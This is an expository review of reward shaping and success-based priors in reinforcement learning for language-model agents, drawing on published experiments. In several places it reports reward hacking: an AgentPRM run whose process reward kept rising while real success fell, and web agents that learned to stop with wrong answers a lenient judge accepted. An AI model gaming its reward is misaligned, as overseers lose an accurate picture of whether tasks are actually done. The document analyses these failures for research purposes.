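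Some random exploration would fix this small example, but on large tasks the delay can be much worse. According to earlier results that Wiewiora cites, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low, but only polynomially if they are too high and the environment has no randomness. To keep exploration optimistic, a related condition described by Grześ requires every state's potential to be at least as high as the best reward obtainable from it. A resemblance score violates this condition for any valuable but unfamiliar state, such as the living-cell states, which have a potential of 0.2 and a true value of 0.9.

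A language model trained with GRPO keeps no table of estimates, so the equivalence doesn't hold exactly, but it too can reinforce only the routes it has tried. Yi and Song acknowledge a stricter limit for their controller, which learned from a fixed collection of attempts and could not directly learn strategies missing from that collection.

### A prior that changes during training

The cancellation above assumes that a state's potential stays the same, but a refitted prior changes it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives if the reward uses each state's potential from the time of the visit:

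F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent reached s and s′. Suppose the agent enters a living-cell state when the state's score is 0.2, and a refit raises the score to 0.7 before the agent leaves. Subtracting 0.2 when it leaves cancels the 0.2 added on entry, while subtracting 0.7 leaves a penalty of 0.5. A developer can avoid the problem by refitting only between attempts. When reusing old steps, the developer can recompute both potentials with the latest prior, as Müller and Kudenko do.

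Devlin and Kudenko tested their result in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, they drew a new random potential for it, so the potentials kept changing. In one version, squares farther from the goal tended to get higher potentials. Over 100 runs of each version, the agents still learned the 41-step route, but more slowly than without shaping. The agents initially moved at random 40 percent of the time, which is enough to explore a small maze but not the possible routes to a research proposal. The proof also doesn't establish how a changing prior directs the search while the agent is learning, which affects whether early preferences grow.

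### Accepting a biased reward

Some developers knowingly give up the guarantee. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) use a method called MiRA to train agents to carry out tasks on websites. A language model divides each task into subgoals and checks which ones an attempt has completed. Another model, the *potential critic*, learns from successful attempts to estimate progress P on a scale from 0 to 1. When a step takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent earns an added reward of α(P(s′) − P(s)), where α sets the weight. The developers keep refitting the critic as the agent improves.

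Wang and colleagues argue that exact shaping is rarely practical in complex environments because nobody knows the true potential, and that long tasks need frequent feedback even if it is biased. The point about the true potential is weak because the theorem holds for any potential. Exactness requires only the right discount factor and a final potential of zero, and Müller and Kudenko met both conditions with a learned score. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, also use the difference between two potentials, which they calculate with code written by a language model. Their simulated robots succeeded almost every time on two tasks where rival methods had success rates below 15 percent. However, their formula doesn't set the final potential to zero, so it isn't fully exact either.

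A better argument for a biased reward comes from how GRPO scores attempts, which is by comparing their total rewards within a group. All attempts in a group begin in the same state, so exact shaping with γ = 1 shifts their totals by the same amount and leaves every advantage unchanged. If all eight attempts in a group fail, the agent still learns nothing. Methods that estimate the value of individual states can use exact shaping, but a method that compares only totals needs an added reward whose total differs between failed attempts to distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

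ProCredit, which rewards an agent for passing checks partway through a task, leaves such a remainder. As a result, a policy that makes only partial progress can receive more reward than one that sometimes finishes the task. On the three-check alarm task, a policy that always passes two checks but never finishes averages a reward of 0.33, while a policy that finishes one attempt in five and passes no checks in the others averages 0.30.

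MiRA also leaves a remainder, and its training update adds another bias. Wang and colleagues use only final outcomes to train the model that estimates each state's chance of success. This removes a correction, although they present it as a safeguard. With exact shaping, a state's estimated value is lower by the amount of its potential, which offsets the reward for entering it. Without that offset, the part of the update that looks one step ahead favours any action that raises P. If P were the resemblance score in the two-route example, the first step towards sensors would gain 0.8α over the first step towards living cells. That outweighs the true difference of 0.3 once α exceeds 0.375.

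Even so, MiRA worked well. On 165 web tasks, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model completed 43 percent after full training and about 35 percent when Wang and colleagues removed the potential critic. When each agent had eight attempts per task, the version with subgoals still led by 7.5 points, so there is no sign that it could solve fewer tasks. The experiments show that progress rewards helped, but they did not include an exact version of the same reward, so we can't tell whether giving up the guarantee made a difference.

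In a validation test, about 40 percent of successful attempts had not completed every subgoal, which Wang and colleagues attribute to valid alternative paths. Such attempts may receive less reward along the way. They also acknowledge an "amplification bias" towards attempts that master the early stages of a task, and suggest gradually withdrawing the added reward. In the ten-step example, the new route would rank first again once λ fell below 0.0375, but by then the agent might have stopped trying it.

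The compromise seems reasonable for web tasks, because the task requires most of the subgoals and a judge still assesses the result. It is harder to defend for research proposals if the prior rewards resemblance to past successes, because the prior is likely to be least accurate on new approaches, which may include the most valuable ideas.

### When the judge prefers familiar work

Exact shaping preserves the best policy under the task's own reward, whether or not that reward is right. Suppose that reward comes from a judge trained on funded projects, which gives the sensor proposal 0.8 and the living-cell proposal 0.5, although their true values are 0.6 and 0.9. The agent would then be trained towards the sensor proposal, which is the worse one, even if the developer removed every intermediate reward.

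The web experiments contain a simpler example of a misleading judge. After training with MiRA, the agent got stuck less often, but the rate at which it stopped with a wrong answer rose to about 31 percent. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency in all their trained agents. They partly blame the judge, which often checked whether the agent had reached the right page without checking its answer. Yi and Song used one scorer for both training and evaluation, so similar mistakes could go unnoticed in their results.

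If an unreliable judge is removed and the task has no reward of its own, exact shaping gives every policy the same total, −Φ(s₀), because the rewards along the way cancel. Every route is then equally good. A prior that is the agent's only source of reward can make one route better than another only if its rewards do not cancel, and the best route will then be the one that most resembles the record of past successes.

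## How small early preferences grow during training

An agent can come to favour one of two equally good solutions even when no reward favours it. The agent learns from its own attempts, so a solution it tries more often can supply more of the successes that shape its later attempts. A success prior strengthens this preference, and its effect grows during training if developers keep refitting the prior on those successes.

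### Two equally good solutions

Suppose there is no success prior, and the water-testing agent knows two kinds of proposal that always succeed, one using electronic sensors (a) and one using chemical strips (b). It may also write proposals that fail. By chance, it starts by writing 55 sensor proposals for every 45 strip proposals.

What happens to this small preference depends on the training method. STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, collects the agent's correct answers and retrains the agent on them. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model training as a gradual change in the probability p of each complete answer. For STaR they derive

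d/dt log(p_a / p_b) = (p_a − p_b) / ρ

where ρ is the total probability of correct answers. The right-hand side is the gap between the two solutions' shares of the correct answers. At 55:45 the gap is 0.10, whether the agent succeeds nearly always or only occasionally. The leader's advantage grows as long as it leads, and it grows faster as the lead widens. If these are the only two correct solutions, the split reaches 90:10 after 5.2 units of time and continues towards 100:0. The units are arbitrary, and a higher learning rate would shorten them. If strips had started with the 55, they would have taken over instead.

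This result depends on how the agent learns from each answer. The equation applies when each copy of an answer raises that answer's log-probability by the same small amount, so the more frequent answer gains more. If retraining instead made the agent reproduce its correct answers in the same proportions as it wrote them, the ratio would stay at 55:45.

GRPO gives all the correct answers in a group the same advantage. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, the two log-probabilities therefore rise together, and the ratio of the two probabilities tends to stay the same. But each batch is a random sample, and a batch with six sensor proposals and two strip proposals shifts the agent slightly towards sensors. These shifts are smaller in larger batches, but nothing reverses them. A solution whose probability drifts close to zero rarely recovers. If the drift continues until only one solution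 is left, it will be sensors in 55 percent of runs and strips in 45 percent.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated STaR and GRPO with twelve possible answers, eight of them correct. STaR settled on a single answer almost immediately. With batches of 16, GRPO typically took about 4,700 steps to put at least three-quarters of its probability on one answer, and with batches of 64 it had not done so after 5,000 steps. The simulation supports the derivation, but because its twelve answers are unrelated, it can't show how fast a language model would narrow its range of answers.

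### Whether the leader gains on average

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) concludes instead that the leading solution gains on average under GRPO. It compares training to a Pólya urn, a model from probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises to two in three, and after a second red ball it rises to three in four. The share of red eventually settles at a value that differs from urn to urn. Every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so one urn in five ends up more lopsided than 90:10.

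The urn model explains how an early accident can become permanent, but not how one solution can disappear. Both colours remain in the urn because the share of red stays the same on average, and each new ball shifts it less as the urn fills up.

The argument for collapse comes from a separate calculation. In a group of K attempts, the agent writes solution a about K × p_a times. With K = 8 and nothing but the two solutions, that is 4.4 sensor proposals and 3.6 strip proposals. Each success pushes up its own solution by the same amount, so sensors receive the larger total push:

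expected change in log(p_a / p_b) = η A⁺ K (p_a − p_b)

Here η is the effective learning rate and A⁺ is the advantage of a successful attempt. Lochab and colleagues tested this on a small simulated policy with three correct outputs. Even when all three started out equally likely, GRPO converged on one of them, and which one was arbitrary.

The two analyses disagree because they describe the update differently. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that a solution's log-probability grows with its advantage, however often the agent samples it. Lochab and colleagues give each solution an adjustable number, called a *logit*, which rises whenever the agent samples that solution and succeeds. Lochab and colleagues' version is closer to how GRPO calculates its updates, so the leading solution seems more likely to gain on average than to gain nothing.

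However, A⁺ is zero when every attempt in a group succeeds, so under GRPO both the average gain and the random drift would stop once the agent writes only sensor and strip proposals. Early preferences should therefore grow mainly on tasks where the agent still sometimes fails.

A solution can become too rare to learn from. If its probability is 1 percent, it appears in only about one in thirteen groups of eight, and other solutions keep gaining at its expense in the groups between. Lochab and colleagues call the collapse irreversible once a solution's probability falls far below 1/K, where K is the group size. That is too strong, because the solution still appears occasionally.

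### Adding a success prior

A simple calculation, not a published result, illustrates what a success prior adds. Assume that the agent writes only sensor and strip proposals and that each solution's log-probability grows at a rate equal to its reward. Both solutions always succeed, so their rewards for success cancel out. The prior adds λ times each solution's share of the record to its reward, with λ = 0.1.

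If the developer froze the prior on a record that was 55 percent sensors, the log-ratio grows at a constant rate:

0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.01

If the developer continuously refits the prior on the agent's latest successes, the rate is 0.1 × (p_a − p_b), which also starts at 0.01 but increases with the agent's preference.

| Sensors : strips | Growth rate, frozen | Time, frozen | Growth rate, refitted | Time, refitted |
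|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 60:40 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 75:25 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.05 | 35 |
| 90:10 | 0.01 | 200 | 0.08 | 52 |
| 99:1 | 0.01 | 439 | 0.098 | 78 |

The agent gets slightly more reward for sensors than for strips throughout training, so a small majority for sensors in the record eventually becomes an almost complete majority in the agent's choices, even though the prior is frozen.

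The refitted prior reaches 90:10 almost four times as fast. Its equation is the STaR equation multiplied by λ, so STaR took only a tenth of the time. A developer might choose GRPO because it treats all correct solutions alike, then reintroduce STaR's feedback by refitting a prior on the agent's successes.

The two priors can also lead the agent to favour different options. Suppose the record is still 55 percent sensors, but the agent happens to start at 45:55, with strips ahead. The frozen prior brings it back to an even split after about 20 units and to 90:10 in favour of sensors after 240. The refitted prior takes it to 90:10 in favour of strips after 52. The frozen prior therefore moves the agent toward the option that is more common in the record, whichever way the agent happens to lean at first. The refitted prior amplifies that initial lean, so it leads to the more common option only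 when the agent already favours it.

Keeping the original record in the refitted prior helps only up to a point. If the prior gives equal weight to that record and to the agent's latest successes, their effects cancel exactly at a 45:55 split. An agent that starts with slightly more strips than that still ends up writing almost only strips.

Developers can oppose both pulls with an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, the bonus subtracts ε log(p_a / p_b) from the growth rate, where ε is its weight. With ε = 0.01, the agent's choices settle at 73:27 under the frozen prior, where the bonus balances the pull. Under the refitted prior, they go past 99.9 percent sensors, because the pull keeps growing with the agent's preference. An even split becomes stable under the refitted prior only when ε is above λ/2, or 0.05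 here.

### Locking in the worse solution

Losing one of two equally good solutions may do little harm. The problem is more serious when the better solution falls behind. Suppose strip proposals succeed 52 percent of the time and sensor proposals 50 percent. The reward for success then pulls the log-ratio towards strips at a rate of 0.02, which outweighs the frozen prior's pull of 0.01, so strips eventually prevail.

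With the refitted prior, which solution wins depends on when the agent discovers the difference between them. The prior's pull towards sensors exceeds 0.02 once their share passes about 60 percent. If early luck takes the agent beyond that point, it settles on sensors, the worse solution. Strips would need a lead of about 8 percentage points to reverse the trend at 90:10, and about 10 to win from any starting point.

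A frozen prior can also entrench the worse solution if its record is lopsided enough. When sensors make up 80 percent of the record, the prior's pull toward them is 0.06, so strips need a success rate more than 6 percentage points higher to overcome it. But unlike the refitted prior, the frozen prior doesn't become harder to overcome as training continues.

### Successes the agent never samples

So far, the agent has tried both solutions often enough to learn that they work. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when it hasn't. In the paper's model, every possible answer starts with an estimated reward of 0. The agent samples some answers, a program checks them, and the correct ones get an estimated reward of 1. A correct answer that the agent never samples stays at 0, just like a wrong one.

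Training then maximises the estimated reward r̂ minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r̂/β).

In one example, an agent starts with a 10 percent probability of giving one correct answer and a 1 percent probability of giving another, with β set to 0.5. In twenty samples, it has an 88 percent chance of finding the common answer and an 18 percent chance of finding the rare one.

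| | Common answer | Rare answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 10 to 1 |
| After sampling both | 43% | 4.3% | 10 to 1 |
| After sampling only the common one | 45% | 0.6% | 74 to 1 |

Gai and colleagues use "selection bias" to mean the common answer's better chance of being reinforced. They use "reinforcement bias" to mean that the common answer gains more probability even when the agent finds both. In the second row, the common answer gains 33 points and the rare one gains 3.3. But the ratio of their probabilities stays at ten to one, so in this model the balance changes only when the agent fails to sample the rare answer.

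A success prior has the same gap, since a method nobody has tried can't appear among past successes. With more attempts, the agent would eventually find the missing solution, but a frozen prior still wouldn't include it.

Even an accurate estimate of each step's chance of success can favour common routes. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models a task in which a common route solves most questions, but some require a rare one. A process reward model that estimates the average chance of success over all the questions will score the common route higher where the routes divide, even on a question that only a rare route can solve.

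Bu and colleagues simulated this with a small network of reasoning steps. On the target task, the starting model took the common route 21.7 percent of the time and valid rare routes 8.1 percent. Training on outcomes with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, raised the common route to 91.8 percent and lowered the rare routes to 5.4 percent. Using the process reward model to pick the best of fifteen candidates at each step changed them to 99.1 and 0.9 percent.

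The second method used step scores to select steps, not to train the agent, so it doesn't show how those scores would work as rewards. The model is also built so that more probable routes are correct more often. Bu and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. Still, the example illustrates how a prior can be right about which routes usually work but give poor guidance on an unusual problem.

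### How often a rare success has to appear

A rare solution doesn't have to appear in every group for the agent to learn it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how often it needs to appear. Their agents play text puzzles, such as opening a locked chest with either a key or a hammer. The key normally works four times in five. In 5 percent of cases the lock has changed and only the hammer works, but the agent can't see whether the lock has changed. After one failure with the key, the chance that it has changed is 21 percent. After two failures the chance is 57 percent, and the hammer becomes the better choice.

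The experimenters trained small language models from scratch on nine million such games, which let them control how often the training data included a switch of tools at the right moment. They then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding only the final result.

When the games had often included the switch to the hammer, this training improved decisions after both one failure and two. The probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22 to 10 percent after one failure, when switching was premature, and rose from 56 to 77 percent after two. So if the agent already tries the alternative, rewarding success doesn't always strengthen the familiar action.

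When the switch was rare, training was close to all or nothing. The experiment had nine test rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the rules, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. The best predictor was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won:

D = Σ [1 − (1 − q)^N]

The sum runs over all groups in training, N is the number of attempts per group, and q is the starting model's chance of a winning switch in one attempt at that group's problem. Across 400 runs, the model had a 10% chance of learning the switch with about 10 such groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and a 90% chance with about 80.

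The total number of attempts was a worse predictor, because a second win in the same group adds little. When 102,400 attempts were divided into groups of 4, nine of ten runs learned the switch, compared with one of ten when they were divided into groups of 256.

Failure could also result from too little training. When the switch appeared in only 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the original games, no run learned it with the standard amount of training, which even lowered the small probability the model had given it. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

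If the same threshold held for the water-testing agent, and one proposal in a thousand used living cells successfully, the agent would need about 4,400 groups of eight proposals for an even chance of reaching it. A success prior that halved the rate of these proposals would roughly double that number. A prior whose record included living-cell projects from other laboratories might instead lead the agent to try them more often and reach the threshold sooner.

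The figure of 35 comes from one puzzle world and one training recipe, and most of the models had about 10 million parameters. In the same puzzles, a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser raised the requirement two- to threefold. The experiments also used the model's initial habit as the prior and added no reward for resembling past successes.

### Where real training differs

Most of these models treat each solution as separate, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for many solutions. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues observed one effect of this sharing in a run where the agent never tried the alternative tool on a particular rule, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned the general habit from other rules. A research agent might also learn a method it has never tried by succeeding with related ones, so a solution that is never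 sampled isn't always lost.

The frozen and refitted calculation also assumes that the prior gives more common solutions a higher reward, but not every prior does. SRPO, which measures distance to clusters of successful robot attempts, gives every success the same reward. With plain counts, SASR would score 55 successes without a failure at 0.982 and 45 at 0.979, which is almost the same. The calculation better fits a prior that scores a step by how typical it is of the record.

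These times depend on how an update changes the agent. If each solution has its own logit, and that logit changes in proportion to the solution's probability times its advantage, the time to reach 90:10 rises to about 620 units with a frozen prior and 140 with a refitted one. Refitting still makes the shift more than four times as fast. Developers also refit priors at intervals, not continuously. The prior stays frozen between updates, which would slow the feedback.

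GRPO could speed up this process because it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains four sensor proposals and four strip proposals, all successful. With the frozen prior and λ at 0.1, their rewards are 1.055 and 1.045. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages become +1 and −1. Reducing λ to 0.001 would leave the advantages almost unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor as the difference in rewards. Even groups in which every attempt succeeds would therefore push the agent strongly towards the kind of proposal the record favours. Not dividing by the standard deviation, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did in most of their runs, would keep the prior's influence in proportion to λ.

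## Experiments with agents that carry out tasks

Simplified models show how a success prior could narrow an agent's behaviour, but finding out how often this happens requires training real agents. Researchers have mostly trained them on tasks that a program can check at the end, such as fixing software, using a phone app or playing a text game. On these tasks, rewards based on past successes usually raised the success rate. Few of the experiments measured how varied the agents' behaviour was, and the most complete collapse in variety was caused by something other than the success prior.

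### Matching an expert's commands

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, made resemblance to an expert the agent's entire reward. Their record held 5,000 attempts at repairing software by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which had produced correct code. They cut these attempts into 134,000 steps. At each one, the agent sees the expert's work so far, reasons in its own words and issues the next command. The reward depends only on the command:

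R = 2M / T

T is the combined length of the agent's command and the expert's, and M is the length of the stretches that match. A reply in the wrong format earns −1.

This formula ignores what a command does. Suppose the expert displays a file by typing `cat a.py`. If the formula compares characters, an agent that displays the same file with `less a.py` earns 0.59, while one that deletes it with `rm a.py` earns 0.67, because the shorter command has fewer characters that don't match. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, lists measuring text similarity instead of running the code as a recurring mistake. It recommends running the code whenever possible and using similarity only as a supplement.

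Deng and colleagues used the method to train a 7-billion-parameter model, then tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Given the files that needed changing, the model fixed 14.8 percent of the problems, compared with 5.8 percent before training. SWE-Gym-7B, which started from the same model and learned to imitate expert attempts word for word, fixed 8.4 percent. When the agents had to find the files themselves, the model trained with the method fixed 8.6 percent, compared with 3.2 percent before training and 4.2 percent for SWE-Gym-7B. However, SWE-Gym-7B learned from different attempts, so the data could explain part of its lower score.

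The software experiment had no agent trained on outcomes alone, but a parallel experiment on competition mathematics did. The starting model in that experiment averaged 24.6 percent. Outcome rewards left the average at 24.5, while similarity rewards raised it to 27.6, and following them with outcome rewards raised it further to 28.3. Similarity rewards helped most in getting the model started on problems it almost never solved.

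Each agent made only one attempt at each software problem, always choosing the most probable next token. The results therefore can't show whether copying the expert's commands reduced the range of problems the agent could solve given many attempts.

### Recipes for a phone app

*ProgRM* (2025) directly compares progress inferred from past successes with progress confirmed by a program. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, carries out tasks in the app for wikiHow, a website of how-to articles. To infer progress from past successes, the developers group similar successful attempts at a task and extract the longest sequence of steps that each group shares, called a recipe. If a step matches position κ in a recipe of L steps, its progress is κ/L. A model learns to predict this number, and the agent's reward at each turn is the change in predicted progress.

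A recipe leaves the agent more freedom than an expert's exact command does. Suppose the recipe is to search, open an article, scroll down and tap the thumbs-up button. An agent that finds the article through a menu and never scrolls matches only the second and fourth steps. Its progress rises to 0.5 and then to 1, so it receives the same total reward as an agent that follows the whole recipe. A task can also have several recipes, one for each group of successful attempts.

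The test set contained 150 tasks:

| Training method | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 31.3% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 84 | 56.0% |
| Rewards for matching recorded actions | 87 | 58.0% |
| Rewards from a model that predicts success | 88 | 58.7% |
| Rewards for progress through recipes | 89 | 59.3% |
| Rewards for milestones confirmed by the test environment | 93 | 62.0% |

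The agent trained with recipes completed one more task than the agent trained with the model that predicts success, which is too small a difference to show that recipes are better. The agent trained with confirmed milestones completed four more tasks than the one trained with recipes, and training it for about 50 percent longer raised its success rate to 67.3 percent.

The recipe model also wrongly counted a failed attempt as a success more often, in 7.3 percent of test attempts compared with 1.3 percent for the model trained on milestones. In some cases the recipe model gave a high score when the agent had tapped thumbs-down instead of thumbs-up. The attempt looked almost exactly like a success but did the opposite of what the user wanted.

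Progress rewards reduced one kind of narrow behaviour. Agents trained on them got stuck repeating useless actions, such as scrolling, less often than agents trained by imitation or with the model that predicts success. *ProgRM* doesn't report whether the agents trained on progress rewards also completed tasks in more ways.

### Learning from demonstrations in a text game

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) compared learning from an expert with learning from the agent's own results. The agent, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, had at most 30 moves per game in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet.

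The first method, AgentPRM, has the agent play thousands of games. For each action in each situation, it calculates the average reward that followed and trains a process reward model to predict that average. The agent then learns to choose actions with high predicted scores while staying close to its previous version, and the cycle repeats. Like SASR, AgentPRM favours actions that have led to success, but it doesn't deliberately give unfamiliar ones a middling score. Over three rounds, the agent's success rate rose from 64.9 percent to 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 percent.

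The second method, InversePRM, does not use the outcomes of the agent's games. Choudhury gave it 10,000 demonstrations from an expert, a larger model that won 91.0 percent of its games. The process reward model learns to distinguish the expert's moves from those of the agent and all its earlier versions. A good move that the expert never made therefore counts as a negative example.

Even so, the agent won 82.8 percent of games after one round and 86.6 percent after two, compared with 63.4 percent for a model that only imitated the same demonstrations. Choudhury explains that the imitator had trouble recovering once it left the expert's path, whereas the InversePRM agent learned to correct its mistakes by practising in the game with a reward for resembling the expert.

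The demonstrations mainly made learning faster. After two rounds, InversePRM had won only one more game than AgentPRM out of about 134, and AgentPRM surpassed InversePRM's final result after a third round. The gains were also uneven. After one round, InversePRM had not improved on tasks involving two objects. The agent still won 35.3 percent of these games, compared with the expert's 94.1 percent, but it won 64.7 percent after the second round.

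Neither agent did better than the expert with one attempt at each move. AgentPRM stopped at a similar level to InversePRM without copying anyone, so copying the expert may not be what limited InversePRM. Choudhury suspects that the small model had reached the limit of its capacity.

Some of the early difficulty came from a lack of varied attempts. In another experiment, Choudhury instructed the agent to explore possible strategies when generating attempts, then removed the instruction before updating the model. With the same starting model and process reward model, first-round success peaked at 84 percent, compared with 73.9 percent without the instruction.

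Choudhury also found clear evidence of reward hacking. In an AgentPRM run whose process reward model was trained on 10,000 games, the success rate peaked at 82 percent and then fell to 70 percent, while the process reward kept rising. The game's own check of success revealed the problem, but comparing several reward models trained on different parts of the data did not, because their scores all rose too.

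Refitting the process reward model on new games reduced this kind of error and allowed further improvement. This favours refitted priors, but the refitting depended on accurate win and loss results from the game.

### Replaying the agent's own successes

In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins*, Qin, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained agents with SPEAR, which stores attempts that scored above their group's average and trains the agent on them again. SPEAR creates a feedback loop like that of a refitted prior, although it doesn't score new steps for resemblance to the stored attempts.

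Replay harmed training when successes were scarce. Qin and colleagues tested it on a 32-billion-parameter model that could solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Early in training, the store held only a few successful attempts, and the model overfitted to them. Its entropy collapsed and it stopped exploring. The model was still bad at writing code that ran, so replay reinforced its existing tendency to reason in text before it could learn a better approach.

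SPEAR therefore gives replay little weight at first and increases it during training. Meanwhile, a bonus for running code encourages the agent to practise. Without the bonus, the agent met so many errors that it stopped using code. With a constant bonus, it ran code so often that it used up the available space before submitting an answer. SPEAR avoids both problems by shrinking the bonus over time. It also excludes from the update some tokens on which the agent is becoming overconfident.

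Old successes also gradually lose their influence. SPEAR recalculates a stored attempt's advantage by subtracting the median of recent group averages from its reward. An attempt with a reward of 0.6 has an advantage of 0.3 when that median is 0.3. Once the median passes 0.6, SPEAR stops replaying the attempt, so an early, mediocre success does not shape the agent indefinitely. But if every success earns the same reward, SPEAR can keep replaying an early one for as long as it is stored.

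Qin and colleagues measured replay with and without the bonus for using tools. AIME in the table is a mathematics contest.

| Model and task | No replay | Replay | Replay and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 77.3% | 88.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 56.8% | 74.2% | 77.5% |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 66.1% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 64.7% | 63.8% | 66.3% |
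| 32 billion parameters, AIME 2025 | 54.0% | 56.9% | 60.1% |

Replay alone brought large gains on WebShop. It lowered the score on AIME 2024 in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, but raised the score on AIME 2025 every time. According to Qin and colleagues, the AIME 2024 scores dropped because imitating attempts with many tool calls made the agent's training less stable.

They also report two cases in which the 7-billion-parameter model did better without the bonus. One is doubtful because its overall ALFWorld score and its scores on all six types of task are identical to those listed for the 1.5-billion-parameter model under a different algorithm. One set is probably a copying error.

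These comparisons separate the effect of replay from that of the bonus, but not from the effect of introducing replay gradually. The main evidence for the gradual start is the 32-billion-parameter run, in which ordinary replay stalled and SPEAR kept improving. Unlike ordinary replay, SPEAR also left out overconfident tokens, so the run doesn't establish how much the gradual start helped.

The experiments show that replaying successes can raise performance despite the feedback loop, and that it is riskiest while successes are few. An agent working on research proposals could have few successes for a long time. Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that when tools are unreliable and results depend partly on chance, a final reward can't separate good behaviour from luck, so the store of successes may fill with lucky attempts.

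### Step rewards that preserved variety

The best evidence that step rewards don't always narrow an agent's behavior comes from data analysis. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about data files by writing and running code. One version learned from outcome rewards alone, while another also received scores for its steps from DataPRM, a process reward model.

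After 200 training steps, the entropy of the outcome-only version had fallen to about 0.12 and its reward had stopped rising. The version with step scores kept an entropy of around 0.18, and its reward continued to rise. Its chance of success within three attempts also increased, while that of the outcome-only version did not. The version with step scores reached 78.73 percent on the benchmark DABench and 64.84 percent on TableBench, scoring higher than the outcome-only version on both.

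Whether this result also applies to success priors depends on what DataPRM learned to reward. To collect its training data, Qiu and colleagues had a large language model attempt each question four times. They kept the attempts only if the final answers disagreed, whether or not any answer was correct. Language models then labelled each step, using categories of error that human experts had checked. A sound step received 1, a correctable error 0.5, and an error that ruined the attempt 0. In a spot check of 100 labels, 86 were accurate.

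DataPRM can also run its own code to test a step before scoring it. It therefore checks steps for errors rather than for resemblance to past successes, so an unusual method can earn full marks if its steps are sound. The experiment shows that detailed feedback can preserve variety, but it can't show that feedback based on resemblance would do the same.

The score of 0.5 protects steps that fail but teach the agent something useful. For example, an agent might guess that a table has a column called "dataset", get an error message, and then look up the correct name. Qiu and colleagues found that general process reward models often gave such steps low scores even when the final answer was correct.

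On the DABStep benchmark, choosing the most common of 16 answers gave the right one 38.0 percent of the time. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model built for mathematics did worse, at 29.1 percent, while DataPRM reached 40.9 percent. A success prior could make the same mistake as the mathematics model if its record contained mostly attempts without detours.

Removing questionable examples from DataPRM's training data didn't help either. With 16 candidates, three ways of filtering the data gave scores between 39.3 and 40.0 percent, only slightly below the unfiltered version. Qiu and colleagues suggest that filtering discarded useful variety. Keeping a record of only successes discards much more than these filters did.

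Qiu and colleagues also combined the two rewards so that, as in SRPO, a failure could never outrank a success. Half of an attempt's total came from its outcome and half from its average step score, with the last step's score adjusted to match the outcome. Every success therefore scored above 0.5 and every failure below it. The step scores only ranked attempts with the same outcome, which allowed the agent to learn from groups in which every attempt failed.

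Higher entropy can also be a bad sign. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found that entropy repeatedly surged and subsided when they trained agents on ALFWorld and WebShop. During the surges, agents repeated sentences more often and selected product attributes that weren't on the page. DataPRM's extra entropy probably wasn't mostly noise of this kind, because its results within three attempts improved. But, like any pass@k result, that improvement doesn't prove that the agent found more kinds of solution.

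### The agent that kept reviewing its slides

Making a business presentation is closer to an open-ended task, because many different sets of slides can be good. In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make presentations in up to 35 turns, using 14 tools that included web search, a slide generator and a slide reviewer. Programs checked features such as titles and word counts, while Claude Opus 4.6 judged the design and tried to work out the original request from the finished slides.

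Over the first 200 training steps, the agent's average quality score rose from 0.544 to 0.724, and the share of presentations it completed rose from 70.8 to 95.8 percent. But by step 300, it took two useful actions and then spent the remaining 33 turns reviewing. By step 1,000, it called the review tool on all 35 turns and produced no slides.

Copying an expert does not appear to be the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 had also produced 48 example presentations for the training data, but Kumar and Arunachalam used them only to create the situations in which the agent practised. The agent received no reward for resembling the expert's actions, and the good version at step 200 had come from training with the same examples.

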